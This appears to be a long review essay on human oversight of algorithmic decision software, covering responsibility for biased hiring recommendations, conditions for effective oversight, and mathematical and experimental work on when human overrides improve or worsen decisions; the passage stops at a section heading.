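Baum and colleagues build their argument around Herbert, a human resources manager who decides which applicant gets a management post. April, a Black woman, applies. If Herbert rejected her because of her race and sex, he would clearly be to blame. Now suppose his company gives him software that recommends whom to exclude. It recommends excluding April because it is biased against Black women, but it gives Herbert no explanation. The software has passed accreditation, so he justifiably believes that it has no such bias, and he follows the recommendation.

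Herbert knows that he is rejecting April, but he is in no position to know that he is discriminating against her. Baum and colleagues conclude that he is not directly responsible for the discrimination. They also think he is not responsible through some earlier fault, because he had good grounds for his trust.

They give two reasons to want someone who can be responsible. A manager who may be blamed has an incentive to decide carefully, and April should be able to resent somebody for what happened and demand an apology. They compare her with a woman harmed by a natural disaster, who has nobody to blame. April's situation seems different because people built, bought and used the software that harmed her.

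### Could Herbert be blamed after all?

That depends on when ignorance is a person's own fault. In *Ethics of ignorance*, Wieland (2020) describes two rival views. Volitionists blame a person for her ignorance only if she was aware that she ought to find out more. Attributionists blame her whenever her ignorance comes from a lack of moral concern. Herbert is not to blame for his ignorance on either view, since the accreditation gave him no reason to investigate and nothing in the story suggests that he did not care.

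Herbert may be culpable on a third view. In *A capacitarian account of culpable ignorance*, Rudy argues that volitionists work with too narrow an idea of control, and bases his own account on people's capacities. If what counts is what Herbert was capable of noticing, his inability to look inside the software does not settle whether he is culpable. He might have noticed that it had not put forward a single Black woman all year, or resubmitted April's application with a different name and college to see whether her rank changed. The argument therefore depends heavily on the phrase "justifiably believes", and how much checking a manager must do before his belief is justified is open to dispute.

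Baum and colleagues also describe a version in which Herbert knows that accredited systems may have hidden biases, and so knows that he may be discriminating. People are often held responsible for risks they knowingly take. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) discusses a formal definition of responsibility in which the epistemic condition requires the agent to minimise the probability of causing the harm. Under such a definition, Herbert could be responsible if he had a less risky option, but it is not obvious that he did. Without the software, he would have had to rely on his own judgment, which may be more biased.

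### Could the accreditor be blamed instead?

Baum and colleagues doubt that responsibility simply passes to the developer or the accreditor. So many people contribute to a complex system that it can be hard to say who is responsible, or whether anyone is. A well-tested system may still fail when unusual features combine in one application. Testers often lack data on characteristics such as sexual orientation, and one group can be at a disadvantage even when the overall figures are good. Even the least biased software that anyone could build might treat a few applicants unfairly, and its developers would then have done nothing wrong.

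These points show that an accreditor may be blameless, but not that it usually is. If it never checked how the software ranked Black women, or let customers believe that it had, it would have misled Herbert about what he relied on it to check. The law can also make someone pay even if they were not at fault, as some countries do with the registered keeper of a car. April would then get compensation, though not an admission of wrongdoing.

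Sometimes nobody is at fault, and Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would call the harm an accident. Baum and colleagues find this hard to accept because of the contrast with the natural disaster, and recommend keeping a person in the loop who can bear direct responsibility. But April's wish to blame someone does not show that anyone deserves blame. If a company appoints Herbert so that she has someone to blame, and tells him nothing about the software, he becomes a scapegoat, or what some researchers call a moral crumple zone.

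### Three ways of being responsible

Suppose April complains and a panel finds Herbert "responsible". Kozlovski uses this case to separate three things the panel might mean. Accountability concerns whether blame or punishment is fitting. Answerability concerns whether Herbert is the person who can explain and justify the decision. Attributability concerns whether the decision was his in the sense that it expressed his values.

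Kozlovski thinks that Herbert is not responsible in any of these senses. He is not accountable, because he fails the epistemic condition. He is not answerable, because he can say why he followed the software but not why it ranked April so low, which makes him little more than a messenger. And it would be unfair to call him a racist because of a decision whose basis he could not see.

The verdict on answerability seems too generous. The decision was Herbert's, so his employer can reasonably ask why he followed an unexplained recommendation, and he can reply that he relied on the accreditation. But he cannot give April the reason for her rejection, which is probably what she most wants. The verdict on attributability would also have been different if colleagues had warned Herbert about the software and he had not cared. His decision would then have expressed indifference to discrimination,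 even though he had no wish to discriminate.

### Four conditions of effective oversight

An employer may care more about whether the overseer prevents harm than about whom to blame. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) takes reducing risk to be the main aim of oversight and argues that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions. She can meet any three of them without meeting the fourth.

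Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A factory worker who sees a robot arm swinging towards a colleague and hits a broken stop button lacks causal power, even though he is alert, understands the danger and wants to prevent it. An overseer whose managers routinely ignore her objections also lacks it.

Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, including the risk and what would reduce it. Herbert has the authority to keep April under consideration, has full self-control and wants to be fair, but he carries out the software's discrimination because he lacks this knowledge.

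Self-control is the ability to choose any available course of action and follow it through. A woman supervising a fleet of self-driving cars may lack it if the work is so uneventful that anybody's mind would wander. She could then miss a warning that she would have understood and could have acted on. A quick reaction can still be self-controlled, since Sterz and colleagues count slamming a stop button in a split second as a real decision.

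An overseer has fitting intentions when their motives suit the role. A racist admissions officer may fully understand the university's software yet overrule it whenever it ranks an applicant of colour highly. More ordinary motives can also interfere with oversight. An overseer who must file a report after every override may let a doubtful output pass, and a manager told to invite only the strongest candidates may resist correcting an unfair ranking. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) stresses that the motivation has to last, because the work requires continued attention.

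The conditions can also affect one another. In one experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), people oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. This finding is about how people felt, and someone who feels uninvolved may still be to blame.

### Is an effective overseer just a responsible one with good intentions?

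Sterz and colleagues argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together amount to moral responsibility. They conclude that an overseer is effective exactly when she is morally responsible and has fitting intentions. This follows from their definition of responsibility, so the question is whether the definition is a good one.

This definition of responsibility does not cover everyone whom people ordinarily blame. Suppose a well-meaning overseer stays up all night at a party and then dozes through an alarm. She lacked self-control when it sounded, so by this definition she was not responsible, but most people would blame her as they would a drunk driver. The same is true of an overseer who never opened the manual. Both are blameworthy even though they were ineffective. Responsibility can therefore be equated with effectiveness at best when the responsibility is direct, and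 an employer who finds someone to blame after an accident has not shown that the oversight had been effective.

Responsibility may also require less knowledge than effectiveness. If Herbert learned that the software was biased but not which rankings the bias had changed, he would have a duty to report the bias or stop using the software. He still could not correct individual rankings.

Another difficulty is that Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave the word "sufficient" vague, because a factory and a court need different things and effectiveness comes in degrees. They add that overseers have sufficient knowledge as long as they know enough to achieve their objectives. So nobody can tell whether a judge has sufficient knowledge without finding out whether her decisions reduce harm. If her overrides made matters worse, one could always say that she lacked epistemic access. The four conditions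 are a good checklist for finding out why oversight failed, but we still need to measure whether it works.

### When Herbert and the software disagree

In Baum and colleagues' fuller version of the story, Herbert reads the top ten applications himself and puts April among his best three. She has excellent grades from Yale, relevant experience, a foreign language and a period of work abroad. The software leaves her out of its top three. It may be biased, or it may have detected that people with this combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs. Herbert cannot tell which, so whatever he decides is arbitrary. Even if he wanted to sabotage the company, he would not know which choice would harm it.

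Baum and colleagues argue that this leaves Herbert with a dilemma. If he accepts the software's advice only when he already agrees with it, the software is pointless. If he lets the advice change his mind without knowing the reasons for it, he no longer knows what he is doing in the relevant sense. They conclude that in many cases where he and the software disagree, he needs an explanation.

The overseer could rely on the system's track record, just as people take medicines because trials show that they work, often without knowing how. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) describes an approach that establishes reliability entirely from past performance, so a system's opacity makes no difference to whether its outputs deserve belief. Baum and colleagues concede that a track record can sometimes settle a disagreement between person and system. They add that it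 does not help when both have equally good records, and that in hiring it is hard to establish a record at all. A company rarely learns how the people it rejected would have performed.

Suppose Herbert and the software each judge the same 100 applicants suitable or unsuitable. They agree and are right about 70, agree and are wrong about 10, and disagree about 20, with each of them right about half of those. Both are right 80 percent of the time, so Herbert cannot tell from their records whom to believe when they disagree. If the software were right in 15 of the 20 disagreements, he would have a good reason to follow it. But that reason would apply to every disagreement, so he would never override the software. An overall error rate can justify relying on a system but, as with the wolf program, an overseer cannot tell from it which answers to change.

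The record must also cover the right kind of error. Software could be very good at picking successful managers even if most of its mistakes affected Black women. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* distinguishes an output's reliability from its moral justification, which includes fairness. It also points out that ordinary people lack the statistical expertise to assess reliability, and that a person who contests a decision must find the error herself. April may therefore need reasons even if Herbert could manage with statistics.

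### What explanations can add

Baum and colleagues favour "reason explanations", which name the considerations that led to a recommendation and the weight and role of each. These would let Herbert see where he and the software disagree. If the software treated April as having less experience than the others, he could check her file. If it relied on her college, hobbies and postcode, he might recognise that the college is historically Black and the neighbourhood mostly Black, and suspect discrimination.

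An overseer and the software can have the same facts but use them differently. Suppose Herbert and the software both have the information that April's mother bribed Yale to admit her. The software treats the bribe as cancelling the value of the degree and as a sign of poor character. Herbert, who has few scruples, thinks a rich and well-connected family would be an asset to the company. If the explanation were only that the software would have recommended April without the bribe, Herbert would not know whether the bribe counted against her or only cancelled the value of her degree.

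Such explanations are hard to produce. A neural network may contain nothing that corresponds to a reason, or its workings may be too complex for anyone to follow. One method, LIME, builds a simpler model that behaves like the original on inputs similar to the one in question, and explains that model instead. It could reveal that a program was detecting snow rather than wolves. But the overseer then has to trust that the simpler model matches the original in the case before her, and she will base that trust on a track record, so the two views are less opposed than they look.

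Kozlovski quotes Santoni de Sio's opinion that explainability is neither sufficient nor necessary for closing responsibility gaps. This seems right. An overseer may misread a good explanation, and whether explanations improve decisions in practice is a question for experiments. She may also know enough without an explanation if she knows where the system fails.

### Knowing where a system fails

*Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) discusses the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition of opacity, in which a system is opaque to a person at a particular time if they do not then know everything about it that matters for knowledge. The same software can therefore be opaque to Herbert and transparent to an engineer, so it makes sense to ask what each person needs to know for their job.

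A week-long seminar at Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, discussed this question in the summer of 2025. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues) reports that the participants adopted the four conditions and added that law, institutions and technical design each affect them differently. One group considered a person who supervises self-driving cars remotely and is alerted only when something goes wrong. Before taking over, that person needs to know what kind of vehicle it is, where it is, why it requested help and what the options are. Another group concluded that legal criteria alone cannot determine how much oversight is "sufficient", because someone has to judge how much risk is acceptable.

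*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of the seminar, offers a fuller framework. It assesses effectiveness by whether oversight makes harm less likely and less severe, which avoids the circularity in "sufficient knowledge". It also breaks epistemic access into three steps: the relevant information must be available, the overseer must notice it, and she must interpret it correctly. For example, a warning can fail to reach her screen, or she can overlook it among forty others or mistake it for a harmless technical fault.

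A hiring example shows how little an overseer may need to know about a system's reasoning. Software transcribes recorded job interviews and gives each applicant a score from 0 to 100. Poor sound causes transcription errors, especially for people whose first language is not English, and these errors can lower their scores. The hiring manager therefore gets a tool that monitors sound quality and transcription errors. When it warns her, she can ignore the score and assess the applicant herself. She can do this without an explanation of the score or an overall error rate, because she knows one of the system's weaknesses and is warned when it may affect an applicant.

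This works because somebody has already found the weakness, but no warning light would have come on for April. Gaube and colleagues therefore add overseers who see more than one case at a time. A technician watches whether scores shift for particular groups, and a compliance officer judges whether a shift is unfair. Either can stop the software, and each is supposed to tell the other overseers what they find. However, when the framework's developers filled in their template for hiring, they found that dividing the work could lead two official overseers to each leave a problem to the other.

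Gaube and colleagues warn that people who rely on a system get less practice at the task, and so may lose the expertise they need to catch its errors. They also think real-time supervision may be impossible for systems of many interacting AI agents, in which case people would have to set limits before the agents start work.

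## When an override should help: mathematical models

A hiring manager who gets a warning about poor sound knows which score to doubt, but not whether her doubt justifies overruling it. She can use probability theory to work that out for a single case if she knows a few numbers. Whether her employer should let her overrule the software at all is a separate question, because an overseer can have a plausible reason for every override and still make the decisions worse overall.

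### One patient

Suppose software on a hospital ward estimates each patient's risk of collapsing in the next day, and the staff move anyone whose risk is above 0.40 to intensive care. The threshold depends on how bad each mistake is. Moving a patient makes sense if the chance of a collapse, multiplied by the harm of missing it, is greater than the chance of no collapse, multiplied by the harm of a needless move. A threshold of 0.40 means the hospital regards a missed collapse as one and a half times as bad as a needless move.

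The software gives one patient a risk of 0.20 and recommends leaving him where he is. A nurse knows something about him that the software does not use. To work out whether she should override it, we can turn the probabilities into odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. A risk of 0.20 is odds of 0.25, and the threshold of 0.40 is odds of 0.67. By Bayes' rule, a new fact multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio:

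likelihood ratio = share of bad outcomes with the fact ÷ share of good outcomes with the fact

The nurse's fact must therefore have a ratio of at least 0.67/0.25, or 2.67.

Suppose the patient is confused, and that 30 percent of patients who collapse are confused beforehand, compared with 5 percent of those who do not. The ratio is 6, which raises the odds of collapse to 1.5 and the risk to 0.60, so the nurse should override. Suppose instead that he has left his lunch uneaten, as do 30 percent of patients who collapse and 20 percent of those who do not. The ratio is 1.5 and the risk rises to 0.27, so he should stay. Both signs are equally common among patients who collapse, so a nurse who mainly remembers those patients may find the two signs equally alarming.

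The confusion does not justify an override if a colleague has already entered it in the patient's record and the software has counted it. The nurse would then be multiplying the odds by 6 a second time, and would put the risk at 0.60 when it is still 0.20. Often the overlap is partial. For example, the software may have counted a sedative that causes confusion but not the confusion itself. The nurse then needs the likelihood ratio among patients whose records contain the same information for the software, which she cannot easily learn on the ward.

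Meehl's broken leg is an extreme case of the same calculation. Men with broken legs hardly ever go to the cinema, so the ratio is close to zero and the observer can override without calculating it.

### A thousand cases

An employer has to decide whether to permit overrides before knowing what any particular overseer will notice. Suppose that software makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 150 wrong, and that all errors are equally bad. An overseer corrects 40 percent of the errors, or 60 decisions. She also reverses 5 percent of the 850 correct decisions, or 42.5 on average, so the net gain is 17.5 correct decisions.

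The company then buys better software that makes only 50 errors. The same overseer now corrects 20 of them and spoils 47.5 correct decisions, so the company loses a net 27.5 correct decisions by keeping her. Her skill is unchanged, but she has fewer errors to correct and more correct decisions to spoil.

If the software's error rate is *e*, she corrects a share *c* of its errors and spoils a share *s* of its right decisions, then her overrides help when *c* × *e* is greater than *s* × (1 − *e*). Rearranged, this gives the break-even rule:

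*c*/*s* > (1 − *e*)/*e*

The overseer in the example has a ratio of 40 to 5, or 8. To help, she needs a ratio above 5.67 when the software is wrong in 15 percent of cases, above 19 when it is wrong in 5 percent, and above 99 when it is wrong in 1 percent. She therefore helps only if the software's error rate is above one in nine. This rule amounts to requiring that more than half of her overrides be right, the standard that followed from the warning by Dawes, Faust and Meehl.

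If errors are not equally bad, the right-hand side must be multiplied by the harm of spoiling a right decision divided by the benefit of correcting a wrong one. If correcting an error does four times as much good as spoiling a right decision does harm, the required ratio at an error rate of 5 percent falls from 19 to 4.75, and the overseer is worth keeping after all. Her 40 percent may not hold after the upgrade, however, because the errors that remain in better software may be the subtle ones that she never caught, or strange ones that anybody would notice.

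### Sensitivity and response bias

Psychologists call the two shares in the break-even rule the hit rate and the false alarm rate. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, argue that effective oversight depends on reliably detecting errors, and propose analysing it with signal detection theory. The theory separates two reasons why one overseer might override more often than another. Sensitivity is how well she can tell errors from correct outputs. Response bias is how readily she reports an error for a given amount of evidence.

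In the standard version of the theory, the evidence that an overseer perceives varies from case to case in a bell curve, with one curve for correct outputs and another, further along, for errors. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the two peaks in units of the curves' width. One can calculate it from the hit rate *H* and the false alarm rate *F*, using the function *z* that converts a share into a position on the bell curve:

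*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

An overseer who catches 40 percent of errors and wrongly overrides 5 percent of correct decisions has a sensitivity (*d′*) of about 1.39. A second overseer who catches 60 percent of errors but wrongly overrides 13 percent of correct decisions has almost the same sensitivity, but acts on weaker evidence. If 150 of 1,000 automated decisions are errors, the first overseer adds a net 17.5 correct decisions and the second loses about 20. Training both to recognise errors would be an odd response, because the second overseer needs to require stronger evidence before overriding.

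*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the formula for the best standard. With equal costs, the overseer should override only on evidence that is at least (1 − *e*)/*e* times as likely to appear when the system is wrong as when it is right. The break-even rule applies the same quantity to the average of all her overrides, but this standard applies it to her weakest one, so an overseer can pass the break-even test and still override too often. If the first overseer adopted the best standard for software with 50 errors, she would correct about four of them, spoil about two right decisions and come out slightly ahead instead of losing 27.5. She would intervene in about 6 cases out of 1,000, and an employer who saw that figure might well conclude that she was not doing her job.

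Having so few errors to find also makes an overseer hard to assess. She may catch all of them or none by luck, and the formula for her sensitivity, *d′*, then gives an infinite result. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes a standard correction, which adds half a case to each count, and advises estimating sensitivity over several tests.

The right standard also depends on the system's output. According to *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023), a person aided by an alarm does best with one standard for when it sounds and another for when it is silent. Suppose software flags 90 percent of tumours and 10 percent of healthy scans. If a radiologist's own impression is independent of the software's, she needs evidence 81 times as strong to diagnose a tumour after silence as after a flag. Some deference to a good system is therefore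 rational, so an observer cannot tell just from a radiologist's agreement with the software whether she has stopped thinking.

Langer and colleagues extend the theory to unfair outputs, which are harder to define because somebody must first choose a standard of fairness, and the same ranking can be an error under one standard and correct under another. Gaube and colleagues add that how much evidence an overseer requires depends partly on how bad she thinks the consequences of errors and interventions are. An overseer who has to file a report after every override would then require more evidence before intervening, for a reason unrelated to accuracy.

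### What the system's information is worth

Signal detection theory takes an overseer's sensitivity as given. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) try to explain why her decisions are good or bad by examining what the system's information adds to what she knows and how well she combines the two.

The value of information is the amount by which a signal would reduce a decision-maker's expected loss if she used it in the best possible way. The marginal value of a system is the value of its signal and the overseer's knowledge together, minus the value of her knowledge alone. This can be much smaller than the value of the system's signal on its own. For example, software that reads X-rays may be very useful to a patient at home but nearly useless to a radiologist who sees the same things in the image.

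A person and a program can be much more useful together than either is alone. Suppose one person in 1,000 has a disease, and a doctor and a program each detect 70 percent of cases and wrongly flag 1 percent of healthy people. Considered alone, a flag from either one means a 6.5 percent chance of disease. If both flag the same person and they rely on separate evidence, the chance is 83.1 percent. When treatment is justified only above 50 percent, neither flag alone is enough to justify it, but the two together are, which can save lives. Testing the program by itself would not reveal this benefit.

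A person who reasons perfectly can never lose by receiving more information, because she can always ignore it. But to make the best use of a system's output, she has to know how reliable the system is, how reliable she is, and when the two of them tend to make the same mistakes. Amin and colleagues show that for common measures of loss, such as squared error, the benefit of assistance is the marginal value of the system's information minus a behavioural penalty, which measures how far the person's actual decisions are from the ideal ones. If the penalty is larger than the marginal value, she would have decided better without the system.

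The penalty they study in detail comes from correlation neglect, for which they cite evidence from radiologists. In their model, there are many equally good clues about some unknown quantity. The overseer and the system each have some of these clues and average them. The information overlap, λ, is the share of the system's clues that the overseer already has. If the system uses ten clues and the overseer already has six of them, λ is 0.6. An overseer with correlation neglect treats the system's estimate as if all ten clues were new.

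Precision measures how much an information source narrows down the answer. Let *p* be the precision of general background knowledge, *h* that of the overseer's clues and *a* that of the system's, and let *T* be their sum. The overseer's average squared error is then:

1/*T* + 2λ*a*/*T*²

The first term is the error she would make if the clues were separate, and the second is the error added by their overlap. Her error without the system would be 1/(*p* + *h*), and the system's error without her would be 1/(*p* + *a*). In the table, all three precisions equal 1, so the overseer alone and the system alone each have an error of 0.50.

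| Information overlap | Error of an ideal reasoner who sees the system's estimate | Error of an overseer who counts shared clues twice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| 0.6 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| 0.9 | 0.49 | 0.53 |

The ideal reasoner always gains something. The real overseer gains in the first two rows, but when the overlap is 0.9 she would do better to switch the software off.

The effect of a better system depends on the overlap. When the overlap is below one half, even a weak system helps the overseer, because most of what it adds is new to her, but a strong enough system does better alone than with her. In the middle range, which runs from 0.5 to 0.75 when the overseer's clues are as precise as the background knowledge, a weak system makes her perform worse. At an overlap of 0.6, for example, a system with a precision below 0.4 makes her perform worse and a more precise one helps her,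 until at about 1.2 the system would do better without her. At high overlap the combination is never best, so the employer should rely on whichever of the two is more precise and not show her the system's estimate.

A hospital may not be able to leave the middle or upper range by waiting for a better version of the software. If each new version draws more clues from the same pool of records, the share of its clues that the staff already know stays about the same. That share would change if the software got a new kind of sensor, or if nurses began spending their time on things the software cannot record.

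Amin and colleagues conclude that automation is "ultimately unavoidable" if systems keep improving and people do not get better at using them. This follows from the model, but it depends heavily on the second condition. An overseer who reasons perfectly always improves on the system alone, and so does one with correlation neglect if there is no overlap, since her assumption is then true. The model could equally support training overseers to recognise shared evidence, or building software to predict what they miss, and the paper recommends both. Nobody can yet say which range a given ward or court is in, because researchers have yet to measure overlap in real work.

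### Two forecasters with nothing else to go on

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, proved that no simple rule for choosing between the human and the AI is safe in general. The result applies to rules that would replace the overseer's imperfect judgment about whom to trust, such as giving the decision to whichever of the two is more confident.

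In one model, the person and the system are both calibrated, so that of the cases to which either assigns a probability of 80 percent, 80 percent turn out positive. A rule takes the two probabilities and returns yes or no. It is reliable if it never does worse, in any possible situation, than the less accurate of the two forecasters. Every reliable rule always follows the same forecaster, except where the other is completely certain, even though this standard seems low.

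An example shows how a reasonable rule can fail. A doctor and a program each assess the same 100 patients.

| Doctor's probability | Program's probability | Patients | Patients who are ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 40 | 40 |
| 80% | 40% | 10 | 0 |
| 40% | 80% | 10 | 0 |
| 40% | 40% | 40 | 20 |

The doctor and the program are both calibrated. The doctor gives 80 percent to 50 patients, of whom 40 are ill, and 40 percent to 50 others, of whom 20 are ill. The same is true of the program. If each calls a patient ill when the probability is above one half, each is right about 70 patients. If the hospital instead follows whichever is more confident, it sides with the 80 percent forecast in all 20 disagreements and is wrong every time, so it is right about only 60 patients. Averaging the two probabilities gives the same result.

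Neither forecaster could have discovered this from their own record. They needed a record of their disagreements, which would have shown that the patients on whom they differ are healthy. The hospital could then have treated a patient as ill only if both forecasters gave 80 percent, and it would have been right about 80 patients. Peng and colleagues identify such joint data as one way to make collaboration work. The other is independent mistakes, which is why a majority vote of jurors can be more accurate than a single juror. But nobody can guarantee that a doctor and a program that look at the same scan will make independent mistakes.

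The exception for certainty applies to an overseer who is calibrated and completely certain, because she is right whatever the system's output. Her employer can therefore let the system decide and have her step in only for obvious errors, as in the case of the broken leg. Being 95 percent sure is not enough, because she may be much less reliable in the cases where the system disagrees with her.

The theorem concerns what can be guaranteed, so it does not imply that combining judgments usually fails. It also leaves out anything a person and a system might exchange besides two numbers. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) derives a narrower result, that rules weighting answers by confidence beat both members of a team only if the correlation between the members' errors is below a certain threshold. Like the theorem, this result does not apply to discussions that produce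 new answers. Such conditions appear difficult to meet. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) reports that current models do not naturally meet its own conditions on a range of forecasting benchmarks, and that prompting them to make different errors from people had limited effect.

### Testing whether an expert adds anything

An employer with joint data can check whether the overseer has useful private information. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) points out that comparing her average accuracy with the system's is not enough, since a person who is less accurate overall may still have useful information that the system lacks.

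Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, propose a better test. They first sort cases into groups within which no algorithm of a chosen type can usefully predict the outcome. They then check whether the expert's judgments still correlate with the outcomes inside a group. If they do, the expert is contributing something that no algorithm of that type has extracted from the data. The size of the correlation gives a minimum for how much including the expert's opinion could improve a formula's predictions. For instance, suppose half of the cases in a group are positive, and the expert says yes to 60 percent of these and to 40 percent of the rest. Adding the expert's opinion would reduce the average squared error from 0.25 to 0.24.

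In one experiment, people looked at photographs of groups who had tried to solve an escape room and guessed which groups had succeeded. The most accurate set of people were right 67.3 percent of the time, and an algorithm was right 72.2 percent of the time. Even so, the people's guesses helped predict success among photographs that the algorithm could not tell apart.

The other main experiment used 500 chest X-rays, eight leading algorithms and three radiologists, who looked for a collapsed lung. The radiologists were no better than the algorithms overall. But all eight algorithms classified the same 148 patients (29.6 percent) as having the condition, so their answers could not help distinguish who in this group actually had it. One radiologist correctly cleared 42.9 percent of the patients in the group who did not have the condition, but also wrongly cleared 16 percent of those who did.

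Alur and colleagues present this as a group in which radiologists can improve on the algorithms, but the break-even rule suggests a more modest conclusion. Their percentages imply that 106 of the 148 patients had the condition and 42 did not. Letting this radiologist overrule the algorithms would have corrected 18 wrong answers and made 17 correct ones wrong. Of the other two radiologists, one would have produced a net gain of one correct answer and the other a net loss of nine. All three had real information, but if every error is equally bad, a hospital would gain almost nothing by giving them the final say. It might gain more by feeding their opinions into a formula. Giving them the final say might also help more if a false diagnosis were much worse than a missed one. The study used the majority vote of five other radiologists as the correct diagnosis, so the test may have rewarded agreement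 with colleagues.

The method assumes that decisions do not affect the outcomes used to judge them. This is true of diagnosis, because naming a disease does not cause it, but not of bail, because a defendant in jail cannot miss his court date. Researchers studying bail must also find a way to separate a judge's skill from her leniency.

### An overseer with different aims

In the models so far, the overseer wants what her employer wants. *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (Xu, 2024) drops this assumption. In this model, an agency sees a system's prediction and then either acts on it directly or hands the case to an agent, who has private information but may have different priorities.

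A child protection agency might want to investigate any report with a risk above 0.40, while its caseworker, for whom investigations are hard work, would investigate only above 0.55. Xu calls the range between these two values the disagreement interval. She proves that handing over a case benefits the agency if and only if the caseworker's information could move the risk to either side of this interval. He must be able to learn something that would change the decision, and the agency must agree with what he would do in each case if it knew what he knew.

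If an overseer requires a higher risk than the agency does before he will investigate, knowing more can make his decisions worse for the agency. Suppose the system puts the risk at 0.60. A caseworker with no information of his own would investigate, as the agency wants. Suppose he then gets a clue that moves the risk to 0.50 or 0.70 with equal probability. At 0.50 he drops the case, although the agency would have pursued it. With a much better clue, one that moved the risk to 0.30 or 0.90 with equal probability, he would still drop half of the cases, but the agency would agree. A moderately informed caseworker can therefore serve the agency worse than one who knows nothing extra or one who knows much more. Better information for the caseworker can hurt the agency only if it cannot take the decision back from him.

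Xu concludes that a rule requiring a human decision in every case will make some decisions worse, unless the agent's aims match the agency's exactly or his information can settle the matter for certain. She also shows that giving the agent the most accurate prediction available can be worse than giving him none, because it may move his final belief into the disagreement interval when his own information would have left it outside. The best system for the agency may therefore inform him fully about one kind of case and withhold information about the other.

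That last result is uncomfortable because an agency that followed it would deliberately widen the information gap, then expect the caseworker to answer for decisions the agency had steered. Xu also warns that users may stop trusting a system if they notice it is strategic. The model assumes that each side knows the other's priorities and how good the other's information is, and that the caseworker draws perfect conclusions from the evidence. In practice, agencies rarely know whether a caseworker who closes many files is well informed or just overworked.

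Xu's warning is similar to that of Amin and colleagues, but their models make opposite assumptions. Amin and colleagues assume an overseer who has the right aims but reasons badly, whereas Xu assumes one who reasons perfectly but has the wrong aims. The first problem calls for training and the second for different incentives, but an employer cannot tell which it has just from seeing that overrides do harm.

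### Numbers that have to come from people

The overseer who corrects 40 percent of errors and turns 5 percent of correct decisions into errors is hypothetical, and so is the nurse who counts her patient's confusion twice. Researchers can use these models to calculate what follows if people behave as assumed, but they have to observe people to find out whether they do.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reports such figures from ten datasets, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting fake videos. In 21 percent of cases the person's first answer was wrong and the software's advice was right, and people rejected the advice 66 percent of the time. In another 13 percent the person was right and the software wrong, and people rejected the advice 80 percent of the time. The ratio of 80 to 66 is 1.2, below the 1.6 or so that the break-even rule requires. Following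 the software in every disagreement would have produced three or four more right answers per 100 cases.

These averages hide large differences, and on some tasks people with advice did beat the software. But on average they were poor at telling wrong advice from right, with a *d′* of about 0.4. Berger and colleagues simulated a procedure that keeps the judgments independent, in which a second person who had not seen the advice broke the tie if the first person and the software disagreed. This raised accuracy by about 4.5 percentage points compared with giving people advice.

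The way software presents its output can also change how much evidence an overseer requires. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people to judge whether certain words in a set shared a theme. Those who saw a recommendation accepted a theme on weaker evidence than those who worked alone, though the two groups were about equally accurate. People who could explore the evidence without seeing a recommendation required about as much evidence as those who worked alone. Signal detection theory can measure this shift but could not have predicted it, so an employer who has measured an overseer's hits and false alarms on one screen design would have to measure them again after changing the design.

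## Laboratory experiments on combining private knowledge with a system's advice

An overseer's hits and false alarms show how good her overrides are, but not whether she was using private information or guessing. Experimenters can tell which, because they control what the person sees and what the system uses.

### Averaging with a constant weight

People who know something useful that an algorithm does not use still often make its predictions worse. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, suspected that a simple habit was the cause. A person makes her own prediction, looks at the algorithm's, and settles on a weighted average of the two. She uses the same weight every time, whether or not she has private information about the case at hand. If *w* is the weight she gives to the algorithm, then:

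final prediction = *w* × algorithm's prediction + (1 − *w*) × own prediction

They call this habit naive advice-weighting. Suppose a shop manager has to forecast sales of ten products. The software predicts 100 units of each, which is exactly right for nine of them. A local festival will raise sales of the tenth by 80 units. The software has no data on festivals, but the manager knows about this one and judges its effect correctly. However, she underestimates ordinary demand, so on her own she would forecast 80 units of each of the nine ordinary products and 160 of the tenth.

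| What the manager does | Nine ordinary products (true sales 100) | Festival product (true sales 180) | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the software | 100 | 100 | 8 |
| Uses her own forecasts | 80 | 160 | 20 |
| Averages the two equally | 90 | 130 | 14 |
| Uses her own forecast only for the festival product | 100 | 160 | 2 |
| Adds 80 to the software's forecast for the festival product | 100 | 180 | 0 |

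Only the manager knows about the festival, yet averaging her forecast with the software's gives her a larger error than following the software would. She stays too close to the software on the festival product, falling 50 units short, and moves away from it for no good reason on the other nine. Changing the weight would not solve the problem, since no constant weight brings the average error below 8.

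In the first experiment, which ran online, people predicted demand for 20 products and could see an algorithm's predictions. Balakrishnan and colleagues found that participants leaned towards a constant weight, which increased their prediction error by 20 to 61 percent.

Someone who checked only the festival product would therefore conclude that the manager trusts the software too much, while someone who checked only the other nine would suspect algorithm aversion, even though her habit is the same in both cases. Telling her to trust the software more would improve the nine forecasts but make the festival product's worse.

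### Telling people which variables the system uses

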